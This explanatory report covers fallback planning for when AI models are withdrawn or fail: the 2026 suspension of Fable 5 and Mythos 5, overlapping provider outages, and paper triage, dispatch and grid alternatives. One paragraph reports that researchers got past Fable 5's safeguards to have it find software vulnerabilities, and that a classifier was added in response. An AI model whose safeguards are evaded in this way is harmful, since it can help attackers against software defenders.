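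Knight's staff suspected the new code, so they removed it from the other seven servers, where it had been working correctly. Those servers still held Power Peg, and incoming orders still carried the flag, so the removal spread the fault to them. The router turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades. Knight had restored the old software but left the new inputs in place, much like the support company with its refunds in dollars and cents. Blocking the flagged orders or disconnecting the router would have been safer than guessing which code was at fault.

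Automated updates can also undo a successful rollback. Early on July 25, 2026, an incompatible configuration update disrupted ChatGPT and OpenAI's service for software developers. OpenAI restored service after 51 minutes by reverting the update (OpenAI, 2026). But a separate bug had kept engineers from properly blocking the bad configuration, so an automated system reinstalled it, and users had another 34 minutes of errors. Anyone who rolls back a model should also suspend the automation that installs updates, and check an hour later which version is running.

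### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against misuse, and Claude Mythos 5 went, with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organizations that defend computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export-control order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday, June 12. The order barred every foreign national from both versions, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff.

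US law treats giving a foreign national in the United States access to controlled technology as an export to that person's home country, as the law firm Steptoe explains in *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order*. Anthropic could not reliably check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both versions for all customers without warning. ABC News had reported the shutdown by 10:29 that evening in *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Buying access through another company did not help, because Amazon's cloud service also revoked both versions for all users in all regions, according to a notice copied in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026).

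The order named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model, stayed available, so most customers could go back to it the same evening. Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* (2026) judged the immediate effect limited because Fable 5 had been live for only three days. Few companies had had time to retune their prompts and tools for it. The same order a year later would have been much more disruptive.

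Gartner also advised customers to decide task by task whether to accept the provider's default replacement, and to pause any task for which lower quality, different safety behavior or different use of tools would be unacceptable. Work that depended on the newest model's abilities might have to go back to people.

The customers who complained most were in that position. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), security teams had been using Mythos to find software flaws before attackers did. More than a hundred technology executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, signed a letter asking the government to lift the ban. *Anthropic’s Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity* (Willing, 2026) quotes Alistair Carns, a British member of parliament, who wrote that hospitals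 in Britain had been piloting the model. He named no hospital, and neither article describes an interruption to patient care. The episode is good evidence that a model can disappear abruptly, but weaker evidence of how its loss affects an essential service.

The replacement model also had problems. Anthropic's *Elevated errors for Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) records 42 minutes of errors on June 17. Anthropic posted two more notices that day and a fourth on June 19. Extra load from customers moving over from Fable 5 may have contributed, but Anthropic gave no cause, and nothing published settles the question. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) records a similar 22-minute incident on June 8, before Fable 5 was released.

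The government allowed some US organizations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on July 1, 19 days after switching it off. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order followed a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic added a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocked more harmless requests than before during routine coding, so a company that had tested Fable 5 in June needed to test it again in July.

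Some customers may never have returned to it. Cosmic's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* (2026), a notice from a software platform, told users that any automated work rerouted to Opus 4.8 would stay there until they switched it back. This default is cautious, but someone needs a list of the rerouted work in order to switch it back.

### Routine switches from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8

Even before the order, Opus 4.8 answered some requests sent to Fable 5. When a classifier flags a request about a subject such as cybersecurity or biology, Opus 4.8 answers it and the user sees a notice. At launch, Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The testing company Artificial Analysis saw it on roughly 8% of the tasks in its main set of tests, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. The figures are compatible because test tasks may not resemble what ordinary users ask.

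These routine switches gave Anthropic a working way to move requests from one model to the other, but like any cascade for individual requests, they were a poor test of what would happen if the first model were withdrawn. If 5% of sessions normally use the second model, fully withdrawing the first multiplies the second's traffic by twenty. A support company might also have seen Opus 4.8 answer an occasional computer security question without learning how it handled billing questions.

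Businesses that connect their own software to Fable 5 have to set up the switch to another model themselves. Without it they get a refusal, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* says arrives with the status code for a successful response. A circuit breaker that counts only errors and timeouts would record the refusal as a success, so the model could repeatedly refuse requests without triggering the fallback. To detect refusals, the software has to check the stated reason for stopping as well as the status code.

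### When several providers fail together

Many companies keep an account with a second AI provider in case the first one fails. On September 3, 2026, this would have been little help to a company whose two providers were among OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI, because all three had overlapping outages. Errors began on Anthropic's Claude models at about 13:23 UTC and on SpaceXAI's Grok at 13:30, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*. OpenAI's ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex followed at 14:43, according to company statements reported in Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). Some users also had trouble with Google's Gemini, but Google acknowledged no incident.

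Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, calculated that the three confirmed outages overlapped for 93 minutes, from the start of OpenAI's problem to the end of Anthropic's at 16:16. OpenAI reported a fix at 15:17 and then a second period of errors, so all three may have been failing together for as little as 34 minutes. The outages were partial, so many users could still reach at least one of the services.

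Going back to an older Claude model would not have helped either. Anthropic's updates, copied in IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), list the older Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 among the affected models. At 15:25, most of the affected models had recovered, but Opus 4.8 and one other had not. An older version protects against a bad update, but it often runs on the same machines as its successor.

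Nobody has shown that the three outages had a common cause. OpenAI blamed a routing error, Anthropic an infrastructure problem, and SpaceXAI an outage at its computing center in Memphis. SpaceXAI also apologized to its "impacted compute partners", so other companies evidently use that center. Two AI services with different owners can therefore depend on one building, and customers can't easily tell when they do. Problems can also start well outside the model. OpenAI (2026) traced its trouble on July 23, 2026, to failed network maintenance at an infrastructure supplier, and the configuration error followed on July 25.

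Outages at different AI services occasionally overlap. Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024) reported that ChatGPT, Claude and the search service Perplexity all failed on the same morning in June 2024. The Cloudflare outage of November 2025 is a clearer case of failures caused by a shared supplier.

### The arithmetic of shared failures

In engineering, a common-cause failure is a single event that disables both a system and its replacement. Even a few such failures can cancel most of the benefit of a second provider. Suppose two services are each down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both are down at once 0.01% of the time (0.01 × 0.01), or about 53 minutes a year.

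Now suppose that a tenth of each service's failures come from events that disable both. Those events alone disable both services for 0.1% of the year. The remaining failures are independent and overlap 0.009 × 0.009, or about 0.008%, of the time. The total is about 0.11%, or nine and a half hours a year, about eleven times as much as before. In general, if each service is down for a fraction p of the time and a fraction b of its failures are shared, both are down for about bp + ((1 − b)p)² of the time. As b grows, the first term soon dominates, as the table shows for services that are each down 1% of the time. For three services, the table assumes that a shared failure disables all of them.

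| Share of failures in common | Two services both down | Three services all down |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53 minutes a year | 32 seconds a year |
| 1% | 1.7 hours | 53 minutes |
| 10% | 9.5 hours | 8.8 hours |
| 50% | 44 hours | 44 hours |

If providers share a tenth of their failures, adding a third provider cuts downtime by about 40 minutes a year, while removing half of the shared causes would cut it by well over four hours. A company with two providers should look for what they have in common before paying for a third. The most likely shared parts are often the company's own, such as a single internet connection, a single login system, or the one program that routes messages to both providers.

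The true value of b can't be determined from September 3. If three services were each down 1% of the time and failed independently, it would take about 177 years to accumulate the 93 minutes of overlap seen that morning. But partial outages are common, and if each service has elevated errors 3% of the time, the expected overlap rises to 14 minutes a year, which would add up to 93 minutes in less than seven years. Failures may also cluster in working hours, when demand is high and engineers are making changes. Estimating b takes years of incident records with causes attached, and providers often don't publish the causes.

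### Models that make the same mistakes

Models from two providers can both be online and give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

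The 60% figure covers only cases in which both models have already failed. It isn't the chance that a second model fails wherever the first did, so a second model may still correct many of the first one's errors. But the finding weakens the case for a common practice, in which an operator has another model check the first and treats agreement as confirmation. It also suggests that buying the two best models on the market may provide less variety than an operator would expect from two separate companies.

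When a hospital withdraws a model for bad advice, it should test the replacement on the cases that exposed the fault before relying on it. If both models underestimate the same patients' risk, changing providers will not make those patients safer. A plain scoring chart may be the better choice for them even if it is less accurate overall, because it fails for different reasons.

### When an older model is the wrong choice

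An older model may share the flaw that led to the withdrawal. In June 2026, Anthropic's own tests found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same software vulnerabilities that Amazon reported Fable 5 had found. Every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the report's one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic cited this as a reason the order was unjustified. For a customer planning a fallback, it also means that Opus 4.8 was legal to use but no safer in this respect. If the government had based the order on what a model could do, the order might have covered Opus 4.8 too.

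An older model also doesn't help when conditions have changed, as they had for Michigan's sepsis model during the pandemic. And if nobody knows which change caused a problem, going back a version is a guess, and a wrong guess can be expensive, as it was for Knight Capital.

Sometimes the older model is no longer available. On June 15, 2026, three days after the shutdown of Fable 5, Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, and requests to them began to return errors, according to *All issues*, the Claude Marketplaces newsletter archive. A company that had named either model in its emergency plan a year earlier and not checked since would have had nothing to roll back to in a week when it might have wanted to. A monthly test request to the backup model or a calendar entry for its retirement date would reveal the problem in time.

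Finally, an older version may lack a security fix. If an operator had saved the whole June configuration of Fable 5, including its safeguards, and could restore it, the technique blocked by the July classifier would work again. Similarly, a hospital that saves last year's model with last year's software also keeps the holes that attackers have since learned to use. The saved set needs security updates for as long as it remains the fallback, and the operator must retest the unused model after each one.

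## Rules, scores and scripts in triage, dispatch and customer support

If no suitable model is available, a service can fall back on rules that people wrote in advance. Triage nurses have numbered schemes, ambulance dispatchers have cards of questions, and support departments have phone menus and forms. All of these can run on paper or very simple software. The accuracy a service loses by using them depends heavily on which model they replace. In at least one large comparison, a score that nurses can add up by hand did better than a widely installed commercial model.

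### One patient through the Emergency Severity Index

The Emergency Severity Index (ESI) is a five-level triage scheme in which a nurse works through four questions in order. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) reports that 94% of US emergency departments use it, so a nurse whose AI triage model becomes unavailable usually goes back to a scheme she already knows.

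One of the handbook's examples is a 57-year-old who has been coughing for several days and had a fever last night.

1. Does the patient need a lifesaving intervention now, such as help with breathing? If so, the level is 1. This patient is talking, so the nurse goes on.
2. Is the situation high-risk, or is the patient confused, lethargic or in severe pain or distress? If so, the level is 2. Nothing obvious suggests it yet.
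3. How many kinds of resource will the patient need before a doctor can decide what happens next? None means level 5, one means level 4, and two or more mean level 3. Blood tests count as one resource however many the laboratory runs, and a chest X-ray is another, so this patient starts at level 3.
4. Are the vital signs outside the safe range? For an adult, that means a pulse above 100, more than 20 breaths a minute, or an oxygen saturation below 92%. This patient has a pulse of 100, takes 26 breaths a minute and has a saturation of 90%. The nurse moves the patient up to level 2.

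The last step matters because some very ill people look well. The handbook cites an Iranian study of 551 patients whom nurses moved from level 3 to level 2. Of these, 97.8% had a fast pulse or fast breathing. A nurse who is too busy to count breaths will leave some of these patients in the waiting room.

The second and third questions in ESI call for judgment, and the handbook restricts the scheme to nurses with experience of both emergency care and triage, so a hospital can't hand the chart to a receptionist when the model is unavailable. Even trained nurses often disagree with the reference answer. The handbook cites studies in which they chose the correct level 59% of the time, and another in which they answered the second question correctly about 43% of the time.

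### Adding up a NEWS2 score

An early-warning score turns a patient's vital signs into a single number. British hospitals generally use NEWS2, from the Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017). Staff score six measurements from 0 to 3 according to how far each is from normal, and add 2 points if the patient is receiving oxygen. They can do this on a printed chart, which the college provides free.

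The coughing patient scores as follows. The handbook doesn't give a blood pressure, so the table assumes a normal one.

| Measurement | This patient | Range that scores 0 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 26 | 12–20 | 3 |
| Oxygen saturation | 90% | 96% or more | 3 |
| Extra oxygen | None | None | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 118 (assumed) | 111–219 | 0 |
| Pulse | 100 | 51–90 | 1 |
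| Consciousness | Alert | Alert | 0 |
| Temperature | 38.5 °C | 36.1–38.0 °C | 1 |
| **Total** | | | **8** |

The Royal College of Physicians' *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017) sets a response for each band of scores. Staff check a patient who scores 0 at least every 12 hours, and one who scores 1 to 4 at least every four to six hours. At 5 or 6, they check at least hourly and request an urgent assessment. At 7 or more, they monitor the patient continuously and call a team that includes people with critical-care skills. This patient's score of 8 is in the top band, and the missing blood pressure reading could not have lowered the score.

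NEWS2 can't replace ESI for sorting arrivals, because it measures only how abnormal a patient's vital signs already are. A patient with chest pain that suggests a heart attack belongs at ESI level 2 even if every vital sign is normal, which gives a NEWS2 score of 0. *Performance of machine learning versus the national early warning score* notes that NEWS alone is not a recommended triage tool, though guidance uses it to help direct patients within the hospital. Hospitals could sensibly sort arrivals with ESI and repeat NEWS2 on those waiting, since a rising score shows who is getting worse.

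### Early-warning scores against machine learning

The best evidence on what is lost by using a simple score instead of an AI model comes from hospital wards, where both are used to predict which patients will deteriorate. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six tools on the records of 362,926 stays at seven US hospital campuses. Three were commercial AI models (eCART, the Rothman Index and the Epic Deterioration Index), and three were simple scores (NEWS, NEWS2 and the older MEWS). The researchers counted patients as deteriorating if they died on the ward or went from there to intensive care.

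The first measure was how often each tool ranked a patient who deteriorated within 24 hours above one who did not. Guessing would achieve 50%. eCART reached 89.5%, NEWS2 83.1%, NEWS 82.9%, the Rothman Index 82.8%, the Epic index 80.8% and MEWS 75.7%. The gap between the best and worst AI models, eCART and the Epic index, was larger than the gap between eCART and NEWS.

For a ward, the number of alerts matters as much as the ranking. The table shows how each tool would have performed over each patient's whole stay at a moderate threshold, which the researchers set to match a NEWS score of 5.

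| Tool | Patients with an alert | Deteriorations caught, out of 16,693 | Patients alerted for each one caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| eCART (AI) | 73,761 | 13,989 | 5.3 |
| Rothman Index (AI) | 76,287 | 11,805 | 6.5 |
| NEWS2 | 107,208 | 13,719 | 7.8 |
| NEWS | 115,301 | 14,055 | 8.2 |
| Epic Deterioration Index (AI) | 121,471 | 13,685 | 8.9 |
| MEWS | 131,572 | 13,792 | 9.5 |

A hospital that replaced eCART with the paper score NEWS at this threshold would catch about as many deteriorating patients as before, but its nurses would respond to alerts on 56% more people. A hospital that replaced the Epic index with NEWS would catch 370 more deteriorations and alert on 6,170 fewer patients.

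At the high threshold, which matches a NEWS score of 7, NEWS also caught fewer deteriorations than eCART (11,238 against 12,711). Its median first alert came 8 hours before the deterioration, compared with 11 hours for eCART. The Epic index caught 8,967, with a median warning of one hour.

Two features of the study favor eCART and NEWS, the tools at either end of the comparison. The study's listed affiliations include AgileMD, the company that sells eCART. The study also used a computer to recalculate NEWS whenever new data arrived, whereas a nurse with a paper chart recalculates it only when she takes the next set of measurements, and she may add it up wrong. A paper fallback would therefore probably do somewhat worse than the NEWS figures here.

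Other comparisons also favor models on average. *MultiCardioNet* describes Linnen and colleagues' review of six studies, in which statistical models raised 4.9 alerts for each true case found, while simple scores raised 7.1. This is partly because the scores leave out useful information. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* notes that NEWS2 does not use age, frailty or laboratory results.

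A model may also call for help by itself, which a paper score can't do. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, describes a study by Nahass and colleagues of a system that automatically activated the hospital's rapid response team. Its introduction was associated with fewer deaths and more activations. This doesn't prove that the alerts saved lives, and if they did, the automatic call may have mattered more than the quality of the prediction. A ward that falls back on paper therefore needs a rule about who phones the team and at what score.

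### AI triage against nurses

At the triage desk, the relevant comparison is between a nurse with a model and a nurse with ESI alone, and the evidence is weaker. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* cites an accuracy of 75.7% for KATE, a machine-learning triage tool, against 59.8% for nurses. In a department with 160 patients a day, nurses would assign the wrong level to about 25 more patients a day than KATE would. These figures don't separate harmless errors, such as assigning level 4 instead of 5, from dangerous ones, such as leaving a patient with a heart attack in the waiting room. They also measure KATE on its own, not nurses using it.

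The handbook's 43% figure for nurses at the second question comes from a 2021 study of machine learning in triage, and one of that study's authors works for Mednition, the company that makes KATE. The 59% figure comes from other research, so the general finding that nurses often choose a different level from the experts doesn't depend on the company.

The largest trial reports an effect so big that it is hard to accept. Boğa (2026), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management*, randomized 18,000 adults among an AI-supported system, ESI and the Manchester Triage System, which is common in Europe. Compared with the Manchester group, the AI-supported group had 61% lower odds of dying in the department, and complications fell from 10.25% to 4.42%. Triage changes only how soon and where patients get care, so for the result to hold elsewhere,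 poor sorting would have to cause more than half of the deaths under a scheme that many hospitals have used for years. The study has a single author, and a hospital shouldn't assume that falling back from AI to Manchester would do that much harm until other researchers have found a similar effect.

How much a service loses by switching off its AI also depends on how accurate the AI was. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found that AI tools rated 2% to 17.2% of cases as less urgent than they were, and 8% to 29% as more urgent. The studies defined these errors differently, but a clinic whose tool was at the high end of both ranges might lose very little by switching it off.

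### An emergency call on paper cards

Ambulance dispatchers used structured questions long before AI, and many centers keep a set of cards in case their computers fail. In a simplified example, a man calls because his 61-year-old wife has chest pain.

1. The call-taker starts with the entry card. She writes down the address and phone number first, so that she can send help even if the line drops. Then she asks what happened, how old the patient is, and whether she is awake and breathing. If the answer to both were no, the call-taker would send the nearest ambulance at once and read out instructions for chest compressions.
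2. The woman is awake and breathing, so the call-taker turns to the chest-pain card and reads its questions in the printed order. Is she fully alert? Can she speak in whole sentences? Is she pale or sweating? Has she had heart trouble before?
3. The husband says she is grey and sweating. On this card, either sign leads to the most urgent code for chest pain, and the call-taker writes it on a slip.
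4. The dispatcher looks up the code in a local table. Here it calls for a crew that can treat heart attacks, with lights and sirens. He finds the nearest free one on a board and sends it by radio.
5. The call-taker stays on the line. She reads out the advice on the back of the card and tells the husband to call again if anything changes.

If the woman had been alert, with normal color and pain only when she coughed, the same card might have led to an ambulance without sirens or to a nurse's advice line.

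A dispatch center can change the questions it asks without changing how it chooses a vehicle, and vice versa. In Quebec, dispatchers use the codes of the Medical Priority Dispatch System, a widely used commercial protocol, but the province decides how urgently to respond to each code. *Performance measures of the medical priority dispatch system* examined 96,099 dispatches there from 2021 to 2023 and compared their priorities with what paramedics found on arrival. The system had classed 61.8% of the dispatches as urgent.

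Researchers disagree about whether that is too many. Scott, Clawson and colleagues (2025), in *Lumping disparate emergency dispatch priority levels together creates an assumption error*, object that the study merged three different priority levels into one "urgent" group. They add that a patient who turns out to be stable when a paramedic examines them may still have needed a fast response on the facts known at the time. They maintain the protocol and have an interest in defending it, but their second point is sound, because a dispatcher has to judge from a description over the phone. For a center on paper cards, a rule that makes most calls urgent gives little help in choosing among them when ambulances run short.

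### AI call analysis against dispatch protocols

*Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial at two centers where nurses use a rule-based question system to set priorities. The trial covered situations in which one ambulance came free while two or more patients with the same low priority were waiting. In half of these situations, chosen at random, the dispatcher saw which patient a machine-learning model considered most at risk. The researchers then checked whether the ambulance had gone to the patient with the highest NEWS2 score when crews took vital signs.

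Across 1,245 such situations, dispatchers with the model sent the ambulance to the right patient 68.3% of the time, against 62.5% without it. Random choice would have been right 55.7% of the time, partly because ties counted as correct. Switching the model off would therefore lead to about six more wrong choices in every hundred and lose nearly half of the improvement over chance. It might also slow the decision. The median time from the comparison to sending the ambulance was 96 seconds with the model and 202 without, although the researchers had not planned to test this.

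The result only just reached statistical significance, and the researchers say that filling in missing data with a different random seed could make it non-significant. Dispatchers may also have repeated some comparisons when they weren't shown the model's choice. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) rates the trial as having a high risk of bias.

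Their review of 18 studies includes only one other randomized trial, by Blomberg and colleagues, on calls about cardiac arrest. The AI alert by itself detected 85.0% of arrests, while dispatchers working as usual detected 77.5%, but only 18% of the alerts were for real arrests. In the trial, dispatchers recognized 93.1% of arrests with the alerts and 90.5% without, a difference that chance could explain, and took 1.7 minutes to do so either way. A center that lost this tool would probably notice no change in how many arrests it recognized.

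The remaining comparisons are mixed. One model was right in 75.0% of cases and dispatchers in 76.8%. In another study, the model beat call-center specialists by 60.8% to 47.6% and overestimated the urgency of fewer calls, but it underestimated the urgency of 8.1%, compared with 6.7% for the specialists. A center might reasonably prefer the specialists, because underestimating urgency can lead to deaths. Lee and colleagues found that none of the 11 studies that built a new model had tested it on independent data from elsewhere, so the models' advantage may shrink in other centers.

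The Swedish centers also show a good way to arrange a fallback, which is to run the model on top of the rules. The nurse asks the structured questions and sets a priority before the model runs, and the answers are among the model's main inputs. If the model stops, a colored mark disappears from the screen and the rest of the work goes on as before.

### Menus, fixed answers and forms

Customer support can go back to tools that companies used before AI assistants. A phone or web menu can sort people by what they need, with options for a stolen card, a payment problem, a lost password and anything else. The last option is essential because without it, people with unusual problems pick a wrong one and someone has to sort them again. The stolen-card option should lead straight to a person or to a program that blocks the card.

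A menu of fixed answers deals with common questions, such as when a refund will reach a bank account. A person writes and approves each answer in advance, so the menu can't invent a policy or offer a refund that doesn't exist. It is also safe from prompt injection because it does nothing with a customer's text except store it, which makes it a strong choice when an attacker has compromised the assistant. It works poorly for a customer with two related problems, who may read three correct answers and still not know what to do.

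A form records everything else for later. It should ask for the account, a phone number, the kind of problem, what the customer wants done and any deadline. A simple rule can then put a customer who loses service tomorrow ahead of one who wants a copy of last year's bill. The form should give the customer a reference number and a realistic time for a reply. It shouldn't ask for passwords or full card numbers, because many staff can read the queue.

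Support companies publish much less evidence on accuracy than hospitals do, but a company can use its own records to estimate how many questions its scripts will resolve. Suppose customers asked 10,000 questions last month, the 20 most common topics account for 60% of them, and three-quarters of the people with those questions find the right answer and need nothing more. The scripts resolve 4,500 questions, and the other 5,500 become forms or calls. Adding another 20 answers usually helps less than the first 20, because each covers a rarer question and makes the menu longer. Making the existing answers easier to find may help more. If nine in ten people found the right answer and needed nothing more, the same 20 answers would resolve 5,400 questions.

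### Rules that nobody owns

A rule that staff seldom use can go out of date without anyone noticing. The first version of NEWS, from 2012, gave no points for new confusion, which scores 3 on the 2017 chart. Suppose a patient with an infection is awake but newly confused and breathing 22 times a minute, with everything else normal. The old chart gives a score of 2, and the next check can wait four hours. On the new chart the score is 5, and the patient needs an urgent assessment for possible sepsis. The Royal College of Physicians' *The National Early Warning Score* says that nobody should use the 2012 report in clinical practice under any circumstances. A hospital with electronic records may still have old charts among the supplies it keeps for computer failures.

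The fifth edition of ESI removed two questions from the second step because nurses in crowded departments had been choosing triage levels to suit the number of free beds. A nurse using a posted copy of the previous edition could repeat the mistake during an outage, when beds are likely to be short.

Each set of rules needs a date for its next review and a named owner who replaces old copies. The Scottish guideline body SIGN's *3-year scoping report* (2026) is an example of such a review. In April 2026 a researcher searched for literature published since the original searches for SIGN's guideline on deteriorating patients. The chair favored updating the guideline but was unsure when, and wanted it to mention Martha's rule, which lets patients and families in England ask for an urgent second opinion. Setting a review date doesn't guarantee an update. The Royal College of Physicians' *Executive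 summary* (2017) gave NEWS2 a review date of 2022, but the college's site still has the 2017 chart.

The owner should also apply the rules to recent cases a few times a year and compare the results with what happened, because reading the rules through is not enough. Quebec had reviewed its dispatch priorities periodically, but according to *Performance measures of the medical priority dispatch system*, nobody had formally assessed how well they worked. If NEWS used to catch 84% of deteriorating patients, as it did in the study by Edelson and colleagues, a sample of 200 such patients gives a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, so a fall to 75% would stand out. A separate sample of ordinary patients shows whether false alarms have increased. The results need careful reading while a model is in use, because a correct NEWS alert can look false if the model also flagged the patient and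 early treatment helped them recover. A shadow run of the rules on live cases has the same limitation.

### Measurements that nobody takes any more

A rule can also fail when inputs are missing. The coughing patient scored 8 on NEWS2. If nobody had counted the patient's breaths and a clerk had treated the blank as normal, the score would have been 5. With the oxygen reading also missing and treated as normal, the score would have been 2. A patient who needed an emergency team would then have received a routine check some hours later.

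Required measurements are often missing. In the Swedish trial, ambulance records lacked a pulse for 11.0% of patients and a temperature for 14.2%, in some cases because the patient never got an ambulance. An AI tool can make the problem worse if it works without a measurement that the old rule requires, because busy staff stop recording measurements that seem unused.

Dispatch has a similar weakness. In *Predicting Critical Outcomes in Suspected Cardiopulmonary Emergencies Using Dispatch Narratives*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) built a model that draws on dispatchers' free-text notes, which may hold clues that a form misses. But if a center lets its staff write freely and stops asking the scripted questions, staff will find the cards unfamiliar when they need them, and calls already in progress will lack the answers the codes depend on. In customer support, an assistant may recognize customers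 from their login, so nobody thinks to ask for an account number on the emergency form.

To fix this, the owner can first list every item the rule requires and count how many of last month's cases have each one. Any item that is often missing should either stay compulsory while the model is running or be removed from the fallback rule, once the owner has tested how much accuracy the rule loses without it. The form should also treat a blank as unknown. For NEWS2, a nurse can work out the highest score the missing values would allow, and measure them at once if that score would move the patient into a higher band.

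### More alarms than staff can answer

Simple scores usually raise more alarms than a good model, and the number varies greatly from place to place. The Royal College of Physicians estimates that in a typical large British hospital about 20% of sets of observations score 5 or more. In the American hospitals that Edelson and colleagues studied, the share was 6.0%. The patients and the ways of counting differed, but on a ward with 30 patients and four sets of observations per patient a day, these rates would produce about 24 and 7 alerts a day respectively. Before a hospital adopts a score as a fallback, it should use its own past records to count how many alerts the score would have raised.

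In the American data, raising the alert threshold from a NEWS score of 5 to 7 would have cut the number of patients with an alert by 55%, from 115,301 to 51,491, but it would also have missed another 2,817 patients who deteriorated. The college advises against local changes to the thresholds because staff who move between hospitals need a score to mean the same thing everywhere.

Hospitals have more freedom over who responds. The college asks each one to decide this locally and to guarantee a response day and night. During a withdrawal, a ward could send a designated nurse or doctor with the right training to patients who score 5 or 6, and keep the critical-care team for scores of 7 or more. The college made a similar adjustment in 2017. It stopped giving a single extreme measurement, which scores 3, the same level of alert as a total of 5, because experience had shown that the single measurement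 predicted trouble less reliably. Such a measurement now prompts an urgent review, usually by a ward doctor.

Dispatch centers can add a second question for calls with the same code, such as whether the patient is getting worse, and phone waiting patients back to ask it again. Support departments can match forms by account number, because a worried customer may send the same request more than once. Each service should work out beforehand how many cases the available staff can handle in an hour and set up the fallback to send them no more than that, with the most urgent first.

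## Simpler forecasts and larger reserves on the power grid

A grid operator that loses an AI forecast can use a simpler one and pay for power plants and batteries to stand ready in case it is wrong, whereas a triage desk that falls back on a cruder rule has to accept more mistakes or more alarms. The grid's spare capacity, called reserve, makes a simple forecast good enough on most days, but when the weather changes abruptly, the forecast can miss by more than the reserve an operator normally holds.

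### From a forecast to a running power plant

When demand for electricity exceeds supply, the grid's frequency drops below its normal value, which is 50 Hz in Britain. If it drops far enough, automatic equipment disconnects customers. Some power plants take hours to start, so the operator decides the day before which ones will run. It forecasts demand, subtracts the wind and solar power it expects, and schedules other plants, batteries and imports to supply the rest.

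The *Day Ahead Summer Report* (2026) from CAISO, California's grid operator, lists forecast demand of 26,655 MW for the last hour of June 9, or 21,690 MW after subtracting wind and solar. Forecast demand plus the required reserve came to 28,292 MW, so the reserve was 1,637 MW, about 6% of demand. If demand had exceeded the forecast by 1,000 MW, the reserve would have covered it, but only 637 MW would have been left to cover a power plant breaking down in the same hour.

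Grid operators correct their demand forecast for each hour as that hour approaches. ERCOT forecasts Texas demand for each of the next 168 hours and tracks the error in forecasts made three hours, six hours and a day ahead. A mistake in the day-ahead forecast does less harm if the operator notices it by midday and starts another plant. Losing both the day-ahead and within-day forecasts is therefore much worse than losing either one.

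### Measuring a forecast's error

The usual measure for demand is the mean absolute percentage error, or MAPE. For n hours:

MAPE = (100 / n) × the sum of |actual − forecast| / actual

Suppose demand in three hours is 30, 40 and 32 GW, and the forecasts were 31.5, 39 and 32 GW. The errors are 5%, 2.5% and 0%, so the MAPE is 2.5%.

Smith and Kimmel (2026), in *System Operations Report*, put the average hourly forecast error at PJM, the largest US grid operator, at 1.34% in May 2026, down from the 1.76% they had reported for February. Peak hours can be harder to forecast, and the two reported an average error of 2.09% for those hours in June.

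Britain's grid operator, NESO, measures the error in its day-ahead demand forecasts in megawatts. Its *Incentives July 2026 Report* (2026) gives an average error of 813 MW for July, compared with a five-year average of 525 MW for that month. The June average was 922 MW. For wind forecasts, NESO divides the error by the wind farms' capacity, because dividing by their output would give misleadingly high percentages on calm days. The day-ahead wind error in July was 3.2% of capacity, better than the five-year average of 4.3%.

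These figures describe the forecasts that operators use every day. To find out how a simpler method would perform, an operator has to run it on past days and calculate the error.

### Another forecast, or a blend

The easiest replacement is a forecast from another company. Enverus, which sells forecasts, reports that its day-ahead forecast of Texas demand for October 29, 2025 had a mean absolute percentage error of 1.35%, compared with 5.76% for the grid operator, ERCOT. It also reports errors of 1.03% against the operator's 3.71% for an April cold snap in the US Midwest. For day-ahead wind forecasts in southern California over two summer months, it reports errors of 12.27% of capacity against the operator's 18.05%. These comparisons suggest that an outside forecast can stand in without an obvious loss of accuracy, but they don't show who would do better over a year, because a company chooses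 which days to advertise.

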